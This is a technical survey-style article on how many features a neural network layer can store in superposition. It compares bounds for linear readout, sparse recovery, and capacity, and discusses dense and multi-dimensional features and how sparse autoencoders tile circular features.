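# Superposition capacity bounds for dense and multi-dimensional features

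## How many sparse one-dimensional features fit in a layer

A neural network processes an input, such as a passage of text, in a sequence of layers. Each layer produces an activation vector, a list of d numbers, where d is the layer's width. A feature is a property of the input that the layer represents, such as whether the text is in French or how positive its tone is, and its value varies from input to input. In superposition, a layer stores more than d features. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how trained networks work, want to read these features out of activation vectors, and the number of features a layer can hold limits how many they may have to find.

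A layer with d dimensions can hold only d features if their directions must all be at right angles to each other. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that networks get past this limit by using directions that are only almost at right angles. This causes interference, because one active feature looks like a slight activation of many others. They argued that interference does little harm when features are rarely active, and tested the idea on small networks that had to compress 20 synthetic feature values into 5 dimensions and reconstruct them. When all features were always active, the networks kept only the five most important. As the features became rarer, the networks kept more than five, in directions that were not all at right angles. Networks without the final nonlinearity (a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero) never kept more than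 five.

Most theorems on how many features fit in a layer assume, as those experiments do, that each feature is a single direction and is rarely active. These theorems are the baseline for any count that includes features active on much of the input or features that need a plane or a larger subspace.

### The additive model

The standard model writes the activation vector as a sum, x = Σ zᵢaᵢ, over N features. Here zᵢ is the value of feature i on the current input, zero when the feature is inactive, and aᵢ is a fixed vector of length d. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often run together. Linear representation is the claim that x has this additive form. Linear access is the further claim that for each feature there is a fixed vector bᵢ whose inner product with x gives zᵢ to within some tolerance ε. Taking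 that inner product is a linear readout. Written out,

bᵢ·x = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ).

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. The inner product of one feature's readout vector with another feature's direction must be small. Two directions aᵢ and aⱼ can be close together and still allow a perfect readout if each readout vector is orthogonal to the other feature's direction.

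The density p of a feature is the fraction of inputs on which it is active. A feature is sparse if p is far below one and dense if p is large. The active count k is the largest number of features active on any one input. The overlap δ is the largest absolute inner product between unit vectors along any two different features.

The example here is a hypothetical layer of width d = 4096, which is realistic for a language model. It holds one million sparse features, 20 of them active at a time, so each has a density of one in 50,000. It also holds 100 dense features, each active on 30% of inputs. All values have mean zero and mean square one when active. The calculations below cover only the sparse features.

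### Directions with small overlap

The best-known count is exponential in the width d. Suppose we draw N vectors at random, each with d entries of either +1/√d or −1/√d, so that every vector has length one. The inner product of two of them is the average of d independent coin flips worth +1 or −1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that this average exceeds δ in absolute value is at most 2exp(−dδ²/2). There are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair exceeds δ is below N²exp(−dδ²/2), which is at most one when N is at most exp(dδ²/4). Some draw therefore keeps every pair within δ, so exp(dδ²/4) directions fit.

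The exponent is very sensitive to δ. At width 4096, an overlap of 0.1 gives about 28,000 directions and an overlap of 0.2 gives about 6 × 10¹⁷. The million features of the example layer fit at an overlap of 0.116. A better arrangement might reduce this overlap, but only to a limit. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), cites the Welch bound, which states that at least one pair among N unit vectors in d dimensions must overlap by at least √((N−d)/(d(N−1))). For the example layer, that minimum is 0.016.

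This is only a count of directions. An activation vector is a sum of several of them, so their small overlaps add up. If 20 features are active at value one and each overlaps the feature being read by 0.116 with the same sign, the interference on that readout is 2.3, more than twice the signal.

### Readout by a fixed linear map

Keeping the overlap below ε/k guarantees an error below ε on every input with at most k active features and values between −1 and 1. Putting that into the previous bound gives a sufficient width of 4k² log N/ε², with natural logarithms. The number of features can therefore still grow exponentially with the width if k and ε stay fixed.

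For the example layer, the formula requires a width of about 88,000 at a tolerance of one half, over twenty times what the layer has. At the layer's actual width of 4096, the guarantee covers a million features with at most four active at once.

The square of k is nearly unavoidable, even though the argument uses aᵢ itself as the readout vector and assumes that all interference lines up. Garg and colleagues show that for any choice of directions and readout vectors, the width must be at least of order k² log(N/k)/log k. Their proof runs as follows.

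1. Collect all the inner products bᵢ·aⱼ in an N-by-N matrix. Its rank is at most d, because everything passes through d dimensions, and its diagonal entries are close to one.
2. A theorem that Noga Alon proved in 2003 gives a minimum rank for any matrix with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere. If d is too small, some off-diagonal entry must therefore exceed ε/k. A single such entry does little harm, as it contributes only about ε/k to the error.
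3. So they apply the theorem to every subset of N/(4k+1) features. If d is too small, each of these subsets contains an interfering pair.
4. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, turns this into a count of interfering pairs, and an average over features then yields one readout that responds to at least 2k other features by more than ε/k each.
5. At least k of those responses have the same sign. Setting those k features to one (or to minus one) produces an error above ε.

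The argument does not require the directions to be nearly orthogonal. Garg and colleagues construct codes in which all the aᵢ point in nearly the same direction and linear access still works, so a proof based only on crowded directions would have failed. The theorem requires a tolerance above √5·k^(3/2)/√N, which is 0.2 for the example layer, and it contains a constant that the proof does not specify. Without that constant, k² log(N/k)/log k is about 1,400 for the example, so the theorem alone is not enough to determine whether 4096 dimensions are too few.

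For features that are simply on or off, Garg and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order for the easier task of deciding whether feature i is on by applying a threshold to bᵢ·x. Adding a bias and a ReLU to the linear readout therefore does not improve the order of the bound, as long as the readout has to be right on every allowed input.

That result bears on the main tool for finding features in trained networks, where nobody knows the directions beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is a small model trained to reconstruct each activation vector x from a few learned directions. It multiplies x by a matrix, applies a ReLU, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to reconstruct x. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the number of non-zero entries in the ReLU's output. Each learned direction together with its activation is called a latent. A latent's activation is therefore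 a linear readout of x followed by a ReLU.

### Decoders that search for a sparse explanation

A more powerful decoder can use all of x at once to search for the few features that would explain it. The classical method, basis pursuit, picks the list of values z with the smallest sum of absolute values among all lists that satisfy Σ zᵢaᵢ = x. With suitable directions, a width of order k log(N/k) is enough for basis pursuit to recover every k-sparse list exactly. This result dates from 2006 and comes from compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements.

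The dependence on k is now linear, for roughly the following reason. Recovery can fail only if two different k-sparse lists produce nearly the same x. Their difference has at most 2k non-zero entries, so it suffices that no combination of 2k directions nearly cancels. For any particular set of 2k features, the probability that random directions violate this condition shrinks exponentially in d. The number of such sets grows roughly like exp(2k log(N/2k)), so once d exceeds some constant times k log(N/k), a violation is unlikely even across all the sets. Technically, basis pursuit needs the restricted isometry property, which means that the matrix A with the aᵢ as columns nearly preserves the length of every sparse vector, but the same counting argument establishes this property too.

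For the example layer, k log(N/k) is about 216 before the constant, compared with about 5,500 for k² log N. Compressed sensing recovers the features by solving an optimisation problem for each input. The next layer of a network only multiplies by a matrix and applies a simple nonlinearity, so it does not solve such a problem, at least not in one step. The compressed-sensing bound is therefore best read as describing what information x contains, and the linear bound as describing what the next layer can read directly.

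Even with an unlimited decoder, whether features can be recovered depends on how their directions are arranged. Shi and colleagues give the example of three unit vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. If values are non-negative and only one feature is active at a time, a ReLU readout recovers its value exactly. But the three vectors sum to zero, so an input with all three features equally active produces the same activation vector as an input with none active, and no decoder can distinguish the two inputs.

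### Shares of a dimension

The fourth result is a budget. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (aᵢ·aᵢ)² / Σⱼ (aᵢ·aⱼ)²,

where the sum includes j = i and the vectors may have any length. Capacity is one for a feature at right angles to all others and falls as others overlap it. Two features that point in opposite directions along one line have a capacity of 1/2 each; the three vectors at 120 degrees have 2/3 each. In both cases the capacities add up to the number of dimensions in use, and Scherlis and colleagues prove that they can never add up to more than the rank of A, which is at most d.

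The proof is a projection argument. Scaling each row i of the matrix of inner products aᵢ·aⱼ to length one gives N unit vectors, which all lie in a subspace of dimension at most d. Cᵢ is the squared i-th coordinate of the i-th vector, so it cannot exceed the squared length of the projection of the i-th coordinate unit vector onto the subspace. Over all i, these squared lengths sum to the dimension of the subspace, so the Cᵢ sum to at most d.

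In the example layer, a sparse feature gets an average capacity of at most 4096/1,000,000, or 0.0041. According to the same paper, if features are uncorrelated with mean zero and equal variance, Cᵢ is the squared correlation between a feature and its readout along its own direction. Such a readout would then account for less than half a percent of a typical feature's variance. Other readout vectors do not help much because, as Shi and colleagues note, any linear readout of N such features leaves at least N − d of the N units of variance unexplained.

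The correlation is correct but misleading about whether the features can be read. With random directions, 20 active features produce interference with a mean square of 20/4096, so its typical size is 0.07. An active feature with a value near one is much larger than that. But each feature is active on only one input in 50,000, so its variance over all inputs is 0.00002, while the interference is present on practically every input and has a variance of 0.0049. The correlation depends on the ratio of these variances. A cut-off at one half, seven times the typical interference, would remove nearly all the noise and keep the signal.

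### Why the counts disagree

Set side by side, the results differ in nearly every condition that could affect the answer.

| Result | Decoder | Inputs | Permitted error | Example layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(dδ²/4) directions fit | none | none | pairwise overlap up to δ | one million fit at δ = 0.116 |
| Width of order k² log N suffices; order k² log(N/k)/log k is necessary | fixed linear map | every input with at most k active features, values in [−1, 1] | ε on each feature | 88,000 dimensions suffice at ε = 1/2 |
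| Width of order k log(N/k) suffices | sparse optimisation | every input with at most k active features | none | 216 dimensions, times a constant |
| Capacities sum to at most the rank | readout along the feature's own direction, if any | average over uncorrelated features of equal variance | no limit | average capacity at most 0.0041 |

The results in the middle two rows guarantee recovery on every input, including the worst case, and differ mainly in the decoder. Those in the first and last rows do not guarantee that feature values can be recovered. The capacity budget also places no limit on N, since a feature's share can be arbitrarily small.

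Shi and colleagues work out the smallest possible case, which shows most clearly how much the choice of inputs can matter. Two independent on-off features share one dimension, with x = z₁ − z₂. The best linear readout explains half the variance of each feature, whatever the density. A ReLU readout takes the positive part of x for the first feature and the negative part for the second, and it errs only when both are on. It explains a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, where p is the density, or 0.99998 at a density of one in 50,000. Garg and colleagues, however, found that a ReLU gives no improvement in order of magnitude for on-off features. The two findings are compatible because Garg and colleagues' theorem counts the input with both features on as a failure like any other, whereas the average gives that input a weight of p². At a density of 0.3 the ReLU readout explains only 0.57 of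 the variance, hardly more than the linear readout, and dense features also cause problems for the guarantees for whole layers.

The results above concern storing features, not computing them. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) bounds how many features a network can compute when a single fixed-depth architecture with n neurons per layer must handle every task in a family, such as ordered lists of pairwise ANDs. The limit is on the order of n²/log n features, because specifying a list of m outputs takes about m log m bits and the weights hold only about n² bits. Computing a given number of features therefore requires exponentially more neurons per layer than storing them.

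### Features that need more than one direction

So far, each feature's value has been a single number. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) define an r-dimensional feature as a function that assigns a vector of r numbers to each input in some subset of all inputs, and call the feature active on that subset. The additive model carries over with little change as x = Σ Vᵢfᵢ, where fᵢ is the vector of values and Vᵢ is a matrix with r columns that places it in an r-dimensional subspace of the layer. A linear readout becomes multiplication by a fixed matrix. The overlap of two features becomes the largest absolute inner product between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. Engels and colleagues prove separate bounds on how many such subspaces fit.

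Without a further condition, the definition would count any two unrelated one-dimensional features, taken together, as a two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its values splits them into two parts, a and b, that meet at least one of two conditions. The first is that a and b are statistically independent. The second is that their joint distribution is a mixture of pieces that never occur together, one of which is confined to fewer dimensions. A feature that no rotation and shift can split in this way is irreducible.

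Their example of the first condition is the latitude and longitude of a place name, which are plausibly two independent features. The breed of a dog, coded with one axis per breed, illustrates the second, because a dog mentioned in the text has one breed and the other axes stay at zero. The test depends on how the values are distributed, not on how many dimensions they span. A Gaussian cloud is always reducible, however strongly its coordinates correlate, because a rotation removes the correlation and uncorrelated Gaussian coordinates are independent.

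Days of the week are the standard example of a feature that is hard to split into one-dimensional features. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, represents the seven days in order around a circle in a plane of its activation space. Rotating the axes does not make the two coordinates independent, because on a circle each coordinate limits the other to at most two values. The days also do not fall into groups that each use only one axis.

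Real data meet these conditions only to a degree, so Engels and colleagues measure two quantities. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations, and a value near zero means that the feature nearly splits into independent pieces. The mixture index is the largest fraction of active inputs that fit into one thin band across the plane, and a high value suggests that the feature is really several features that rarely occur together. The mixture index also helps with a gap in the formal definition, which would count a perfect heptagon of days as a mixture because a line can pass through any two of its seven points. If all days were equally common, the heptagon's mixture index would be only two sevenths, or about 0.29. In GPT-2, the days-of-the-week cluster had a lower mixture index and a higher separability index than typical clusters of sparse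 autoencoder latents.

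## Which guarantees fail when features are dense or multi-dimensional

Each bound on a layer's width applies to a particular set of inputs, such as all inputs with at most k active features. A guarantee gives a width that is enough to read every input in the set, so it also holds for any subset. A limit gives a width below which no layer can read every input in the set. It also holds for any larger set that contains the original, because adding inputs cannot make the task easier.

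Dense features enlarge the set of possible feature combinations, since more features can be active together. Multi-dimensional features add to what the readout must recover from each input. Both changes make the task harder, so the guarantees fail, though the limits mostly still hold. Correlations can shrink the set by ruling out some combinations, and then the limits can fail.

| Bound | Assumption that breaks | What lapses | What survives |
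|---|---|---|---|
| exp(dδ²/4) directions fit | one vector per feature | subspace overlap can reach rδ when basis vectors overlap by only δ | the count of directions, at any density |
| Width of order k² log N suffices for linear readout | at most k active features, values in [−1, 1] | at k = 120 the formula gives more dimensions than there are features | the formula with the larger k |
| Width of order k² log(N/k)/log k is necessary for linear readout | every combination of k features can occur | the limit, if features exclude one another | the limit for the sparse features alone, at k = 20 |
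| Width of order k log(N/k) suffices for sparse optimisation | at most k active features | the width at k = 20; five times as much is needed at k = 120 | the formula with the larger k |
| Capacities sum to at most the rank; minimum overlaps | none | capacity as a measure of readability, which needs equal variances | the inequalities themselves |
| Layers exist that compute pairwise ANDs in superposition | on-off features, very few active | the guarantee at any realistic width | the case of a few active on-off features |
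| At most order n²/log n computable features | none | nothing | the limit |

### A larger active count

When all 100 dense features of the example layer are active along with 20 sparse ones, the number of active features, k, is 120 instead of 20. The width guaranteed to suffice for linear readout grows with k², so it increases by a factor of 36, from 88,000 to about 3.2 million dimensions at a tolerance of one half. That is about three times the 1,000,100 dimensions needed to give every feature its own axis, without superposition or interference.

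If the dense features are independent, all 100 are active on about one input in 10⁵², but a guarantee for every input still has to cover that case.

The guarantee also assumes that feature values lie between −1 and 1. Features with a mean square of one when active, as in the example layer, meet this condition only if every active value is 1 or −1. If values can reach R, the overlap between directions has to be R times smaller and the width R² times larger.

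Dense features affect sparse optimisation less. In the example layer, they raise k log(N/k) from 216 to about 1,080 before the constant, a factor of five. Shi and colleagues give a limit based on precision. If each of the d coordinates lies between −R and R and the decoder can resolve differences of η, the layer can distinguish at most (1 + 2R/η)ᵈ vectors. The information needed to identify the active features grows by an even smaller factor. It takes about 338 bits to specify which 20 of a million sparse features are active, and at most 100 more to specify which dense features are. The layer must also encode 120 active values instead of 20. The factor of 36 therefore reflects worst-case interference in a fixed linear readout much more than the amount of information in the dense features.

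### Inputs that no decoder can separate

Recovery can also become impossible for any decoder when more features are active at once. In the example of three unit vectors at 120 degrees with non-negative feature values, a ReLU readout is exact when one feature is active. When all three are equally active, their vectors sum to zero, so no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

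When two features are active at value one, the readout for each is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. A better decoder can still recover both values if it knows that at most two features are active, because the activation vector then lies in the sector between their directions. Shi and colleagues add that when all three are active, the error has no upper bound because it grows with the features' common value.

Density determines how much this matters. If the three features are independent and each has a density of one in 50,000, an active feature overlaps with at least one of the others on 0.004% of the inputs where it is active. At a density of 0.3, that figure is 51%, and all three features are active on 2.7% of all inputs.

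The 100 dense features of the example layer can avoid such collisions among themselves, because a 4096-dimensional space contains 100 linearly independent directions. Collisions are unavoidable when more than d features can be active together and their values can vary freely within some range. More than d directions in d dimensions are always linearly dependent, so some change in the values leaves the activation vector unchanged.

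### Nearly orthogonal vectors can span overlapping subspaces

The number of nearly orthogonal directions does not depend on feature density, but it does not carry over directly to multi-dimensional features. Suppose two r-dimensional features have orthonormal bases u₁, …, uᵣ and v₁, …, vᵣ, and every inner product between a u and a v equals δ. The sum of the u's and the sum of the v's each have length √r, and their inner product is r²δ because there are r² pairs. The cosine of the angle between the two sums is therefore rδ.

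For r = 6 and δ = 0.1, the two subspaces therefore overlap by 0.6, although no pair of basis vectors overlaps by more than 0.1. At r = 10 the overlap is one, so the subspaces share a line, and a component of the activation vector along that line could come from either feature.

Inner products of mixed sign reduce the overlap, but not to δ. The overlap is the largest singular value of the r-by-r matrix of inner products. If all entries have absolute value δ, the squared singular values sum to r²δ², so the largest singular value is at least √r·δ, or 0.24 in the example.

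Engels and colleagues miss this point in their method for finding multi-dimensional features. They cluster the latents of a sparse autoencoder, linking any two whose directions have a cosine similarity above a threshold T. They then argue that different clusters span approximately T-orthogonal subspaces because the basis vectors are T-orthogonal, which does not follow. Clustering can make the problem worse because it groups nearly parallel vectors. The difference between two such vectors is short, so scaling it to length one magnifies any overlap with another cluster. For example, two pairs of vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.9 within each pair and only ±0.04 across pairs can span planes containing directions with a similarity of 0.8. The days-of-the-week circle does not depend on this inference, since Engels and colleagues identified it from the shape of the activations that its cluster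 reconstructs.

Their proof about how many subspaces fit is more careful. It bounds the overlap of two subspaces by rδ/(1 − rδ) when all basis vectors, including those within a subspace, overlap by at most δ. For r = 6 and δ = 0.1, this bound is 1.5, which is no restriction. To keep the overlap between subspaces within δ, the proof starts from vectors that overlap by at most about δ/r. The guaranteed number of features is still exponential in the width, but the exponent is about r² times smaller.

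Multi-dimensional features increase the width needed for linear readout by a similar factor. If k features are active and each has r coordinates between −1 and 1, then kr numbers contribute to the interference. Applying the formula for one-dimensional features to the coordinates gives a width about r² times larger. Six-dimensional features therefore need about 36 times the width, the same increase as for the 100 dense features. For sparse optimisation, the factor is only about r.

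### Why the limits mostly stand

If a linear readout recovers every feature of the example layer to within ε on every input, it also recovers the sparse features to within ε on inputs where all dense features are zero.

Garg and colleagues' limit for 20 active features applies to the million sparse features even if the layer also holds dense features that are never zero. Take two inputs with the same dense values, one with sparse values z and the other with −z. The error of a linear readout is a linear function of all the values, so half the difference between the two errors is the error on z alone. Since both errors are below ε, the error on z is too.

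The limit for k = 20 cannot be extended to k = 120 by substitution, because the minimum tolerance in their theorem rises from 0.2 to 2.9. A readout that always returns zero has an error of at most one, so the theorem is vacuous at k = 120. With a million features and a tolerance of one half, the theorem's condition holds only up to k = 36. Garg and colleagues state the version for on-off features and thresholds for all k below √N, which is 1,000 here. But their proof applies Alon's rank theorem to subsets of N/(4k+1) features, which requires k²(4k+1) to be smaller than N. With a million features, the proof as written covers only k up to 62.

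Upper limits on the number of directions also apply to subspaces. If N subspaces have pairwise overlaps of at most δ, choosing one unit vector from each gives N directions with overlaps of at most δ, so there can't be more such subspaces than directions. Similarly, a readout that recovers all r coordinates of a feature also recovers the first one, so limits on recovering one coordinate per feature still apply.

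The limits change little when a feature's coordinates cannot vary freely, as with the day of the week, which takes only seven values. If these values lie at the corners of a regular heptagon, a bound on the readout error at the corners also holds everywhere inside, because the error is linear. A heptagon whose corners are at distance one from the centre contains a circle of radius 0.9, so the limits apply with a tolerance about 11% larger.

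### The exception: features that exclude one another

Garg and colleagues' limit assumes that every combination of k features can occur. The following construction shows how much depends on this assumption.

Suppose the million sparse features fall into 20 groups of 50,000, with at most one feature active per group at a time. Each group can then have its own 174 dimensions, orthogonal to those of every other group. The bound for directions guarantees that 174 dimensions can hold 50,000 unit vectors with overlaps of at most one half. A readout along a feature's own direction receives interference from at most one other feature, so its error is at most one half. The total is 20 × 174 = 3,480 dimensions, which fits into the layer's 4096, whereas the guarantee for arbitrary combinations required 88,000.

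The width in this construction is proportional to k log(N/k), so for large k it falls below the limit of order k² log(N/k)/log k. This does not contradict the theorem, because the proof relies on activating k features together that all push the same readout in the same direction. In the construction, all features that interfere with a given readout belong to its own group, and no two features in a group are ever active at once. The largest combinations that the layer has to read contain one feature from each group, which is true of only about one in 43 million combinations of 20 features.

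Dense features benefit less from this arrangement, because the densities in a group of mutually exclusive features cannot sum to more than one. At a density of 0.3, a group can have at most three members, so the 100 dense features form at least 34 groups. On average, 30 dense features are active whatever their correlations. Some inputs therefore have at least 50 active features in total, and the k² formula still gives at least six times the width needed for 20 active features.

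### Inequalities that use only the directions

The Welch bound and the rule that capacities sum to at most the rank do not depend on activation statistics. Neither does Shi and colleagues' lower bound on total overlap, which states that the squared inner products of N unit vectors, summed over all ordered pairs of different features, are at least N(N − d)/d.

The proof uses the matrix of all inner products. Its diagonal consists of N ones, so its eigenvalues sum to N. At most d eigenvalues are non-zero, so their squares sum to at least N²/d. The sum of squared eigenvalues equals the sum of squared entries, so subtracting the N diagonal ones gives the result. The argument also covers multi-dimensional features if each is represented by an orthonormal basis and N counts all the basis vectors. The proof does not depend on density, so the inequality also holds for dense features.

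For the same reason, these inequalities do not determine whether a feature is readable. If all directions in the example layer are random, every feature has a capacity of about 0.004, whether sparse or dense. A dense feature has a variance of 0.3, and the interference on its readout has a variance of about 50/4096, or 0.012, so the squared correlation between the feature and its readout is 0.96. For a sparse feature, with a variance of 0.00002, the squared correlation is 0.0016. Neither figure matches the capacity, because the variances of the two features differ by a factor of 15,000.

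A limit that relies on equal variances can fail in the same way. For example, if uncorrelated features have equal variances, a linear readout leaves at least (N − d)/N of the variance unexplained, which would be 99.6% in the example layer. With the actual variances, the best linear map keeps the 100 dense features and 3,996 of the sparse ones, leaving only 20 of 50 units of variance unexplained, or 40%. Correlations can reduce the loss further, as Shi and colleagues note. If the feature values vary in no more than d independent directions, a suitable linear map can recover them all.

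### Computing with dense features

Constructions for computing in superposition depend on sparsity even more than those for storage. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a layer that computes the AND of every pair of on-off features. Each neuron sums a random subset of the features, subtracts one and applies a ReLU, so its output is positive only when at least two features in its subset are on. To read the AND of a pair, one averages the outputs of the neurons connected to both features.

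This construction requires features to be either on or off. With real values, the sum no longer counts features, and a single feature at value three would make the neuron respond as strongly as three active features. The construction also requires few active features. Suppose at most s features are on, including one of the pair. Neurons connected to both members of the pair can then respond because of other active features. Hänni and colleagues bound the resulting error by a term proportional to s²/√n, where n is the number of neurons. Raising s from 20 to 120 multiplies this term by 36, and offsetting that increase would take 36² = 1,296 times as many neurons. Their theorem keeps s fixed while the number of features grows, so the stated width does not show this dependence on s.

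Adler and Shavit prove that their construction works when at most two features are active. Their extension to v active features multiplies the number of neurons by a factor of order v·2ᵛ·log m, where m is the number of input features. Going from 20 to 120 active features multiplies that factor by about 8 × 10³⁰. They acknowledge that their work is restricted to Boolean functions and strong sparsity.

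The limit of order n²/log n computable features still holds when features are dense or multi-dimensional. It depends on the number of possible output lists, and inputs with two active features are enough to tell these lists apart. Adding inputs with more active features, or with other values, cannot reduce the number of lists.

There is reason to expect a much stricter limit for dense on-off features. Adler and Shavit report that, without a sparsity assumption, a single layer that computed m′ pairwise ANDs with substantially fewer than m′/log m′ neurons would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture. This standard conjecture in complexity theory is that no algorithm can find two orthogonal vectors in a large set of Boolean vectors much faster than by comparing all pairs. If the conjecture is true, a single layer that must handle every on-off input needs nearly as many neurons as it has ANDs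 to compute.

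## The case for counting only one-dimensional directions

The simplest response to these failures is to keep the theory for one-dimensional features and correct its inputs. A feature that occupies a plane has two coordinates, and each contributes a number times a fixed vector, as a one-dimensional feature does. On this view, an r-dimensional feature is r one-dimensional features that tend to be active together.

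### Replacing k by kr

The guarantee that Garg and colleagues prove holds for every set of k active features, including sets whose members always appear together. If there are N features of r dimensions each and at most k are active, there are Nr directions and at most kr non-zero coordinates. The sufficient width becomes

4(kr)² log(Nr)/ε².

A million two-dimensional features with 20 active at a time need about 371,000 dimensions at a tolerance of one half, compared with 88,000 if the features are one-dimensional. Almost all of the increase comes from the squared factor, since doubling the number of directions adds only 5%. If features differ in dimension, kr becomes the largest number of coordinates active on any one input, so 19 one-dimensional features and one six-dimensional feature active together count as 25. Dense features add to the same total, unless one dismisses them as artefacts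 of training sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

The tolerance ε applies to each coordinate, so the error in a feature's whole vector of values could be √r times larger. If these vectors have length at most one, as points on a unit circle do, the same width keeps the length of the error vector below ε. This is because the absolute values of the r coordinates sum to at most √r instead of r, which cancels the extra factor.

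Engels and colleagues describe their multi-dimensional superposition hypothesis as a stricter version of the one-dimensional one. If two subspaces overlap by at most δ, their basis vectors do too, so a layer that satisfies the multi-dimensional hypothesis also satisfies the one-dimensional one. The converse fails because nearly orthogonal basis vectors can span overlapping subspaces. But a readout of single coordinates depends only on the basis vectors and the number of active coordinates.

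Replacing k with kr works for the guarantee of sufficient width but not for the matching lower bound. That bound assumes that any combination of directions can be active, whereas the coordinates of multi-dimensional features become active in groups of r, so only the lower bound for k carries over. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the necessary width is therefore between order k² and order (kr)², and the one-dimensional theory does not determine where in that range it falls.

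### An estimate for real models

Calculating the number of directions for a real model also requires the overlap δ that the model tolerates. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) estimates δ from the embedding matrix, a table with one vector of length d for each token (a word or part of a word). Most pairs of tokens are unrelated, so their cosine similarities cluster near zero, while related pairs such as "cat" and "cats" form a tail of higher values. Guha sets the boundary at the mean plus two standard deviations and uses that value as δ. For Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta with a width of 4096 and 32,000 tokens, δ is 0.0645. The number of directions then depends on which formula is used.

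| Formula | Basis | Directions in Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| exp(dδ²/8) | proven guarantee | 8 |
| exp(dδ²/3.03) | fitted to random vectors | 277 |
| d·exp(dδ²/1.29) | fitted to optimised vectors | 2.2 billion |
| variant with four fitted parameters | fitted to optimised vectors | 40 million |

The first two results are far below the number of tokens, so Guha concludes that training packs vectors much better than chance. To imitate this packing, Guha used gradient descent to reduce the largest overlap in sets of 2,000 to 32,000 vectors and fitted the last two formulas to the results. Guha's estimates for individual models use the four-parameter variant and range from about 10⁵ to 10¹¹ directions for most models with δ below 0.1. Guha sets aside models with δ above 0.2, whose token vectors are not nearly orthogonal.

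Guha warns that the absolute figures are unreliable and recommends using them only to compare models. At a width of 8192, raising δ from 0.05 to 0.09 increases the estimate from 2.4 × 10⁸ to 2 × 10¹⁴. The two formulas fitted to optimised vectors have average errors of 7.9% and 5.4% on the data, but their estimates for Llama 2 7B differ by a factor of more than 50 because both extrapolate far beyond 32,000 vectors.

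A more basic problem with the threshold is that the formulas limit the largest overlap between any two vectors, while a threshold of two standard deviations leaves some pairs above it by construction. If the similarities were normally distributed, about 12 million pairs of Llama's tokens would exceed it. The vocabulary is therefore not an example of 32,000 directions with overlaps below 0.0645, and its size does not refute the lower estimates. The threshold is also a poor measure of how full the space is, because any number of random directions at width 4096 would give a threshold of about 0.031.

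Even if 40 million directions fit, a worst-case guarantee would allow only seven to be active together at an overlap of 0.0645 and a tolerance of one half, which is enough for three planes.

### Whether the list of directions is unique

Any two axes can describe a plane, so a count of directions needs some reason to prefer one list over another. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give conditions under which the list is essentially unique. They consider dictionaries, which consist of unit directions aᵢ and non-negative activations zᵢ, with at most k active on any input. The original dictionary has N directions and must meet two conditions:

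- **Lower isometry:** no combination of up to 2k directions nearly cancels. This is the half of the restricted isometry property that limits how much a sparse vector can shrink.
- **Richness:** for every set of k features, the activations that occur with only those features active do not fit into finitely many subspaces of fewer than k dimensions.

According to the theorem, any other dictionary that meets the isometry condition and reproduces every activation vector exactly needs at least k active directions on some input. If it has fewer than N directions, that minimum rises to 2k. If it has exactly N directions and never needs more than k active at once, it contains the same directions as the original, though possibly in a different order.

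The proof of this last case is short. Every activation vector built from a given set of k original directions lies in the span of some k directions of the alternative. There are finitely many such spans, so by richness one of them must contain the whole k-dimensional space spanned by the original set. Two sets of original directions that share exactly one member have spans that meet only in that member's line. The corresponding spans in the alternative meet in the same line, so the alternative must contain that direction too.

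A circle centred on zero fails the isometry condition. Suppose a point on the circle and the point opposite it both have non-negative codes with at most k active directions. Adding the codes gives a non-zero code with at most 2k active directions. But the two points sum to zero, so these directions cancel, which the isometry condition rules out.

Shifting the circle until both coordinates are always positive avoids this but violates richness, because neither coordinate is ever active without the other. For any set of k features that includes only one of the two, that coordinate is therefore always zero, and the activations fit into a smaller subspace. The circular shape does not cause the violation, since a line meets a circle at most twice and finitely many lines cannot cover it. Uniqueness is also lost, because tilting the two axes slightly within the plane gives another dictionary of the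 same size and sparsity.

Peng and colleagues note that exactly co-occurring features cannot be disentangled, but they argue that correlated activations of one-dimensional features are enough to produce circles. They fed 366 dates, such as "February 29", to a text-embedding model and looked at twelve month-related latents in an SAE with 131,072 latents. The activations of these twelve alone reproduced the ring that the dates form over the year. Under this account, the ring counts as twelve features, even though it fits in a two-dimensional plane.

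### Covering one circle with many directions

The main objection to counting directions is that a circle in two dimensions can be assigned any number of them, depending on how much approximation error is allowed. Suppose n evenly spaced directions cover a unit circle, and each point is approximated by its projection onto the nearest one. The average squared error is 18% of the squared length with 4 directions, 0.6% with 24, and roughly 3.3/n² for large n.

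This inflation affects the lists of latents that researchers extract with SAEs and might then compare with the bounds on nearly orthogonal directions. The bounds themselves are unaffected, because a plane holds at most two directions with an overlap below one half.

Training an SAE can favour such a cover, known as tiling. Engels and colleagues point out that two latents spanning a plane must both be active to reconstruct most points, which the sparsity penalty discourages. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points from a circle. With 4, 8 and 24 latents, each latent became active on its own arc, and the loss kept falling slightly as latents were added, until there were dozens.

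Finer tiling of the circle can reduce a penalty on the sum of activations by only about a fifth at most. Four latents, one along each half of each axis, already reconstruct the circle exactly, with activations that sum to 4/π, or about 1.27, on average. A single latent pointing directly at a point on the circle would still need an activation of 1 to reconstruct it.

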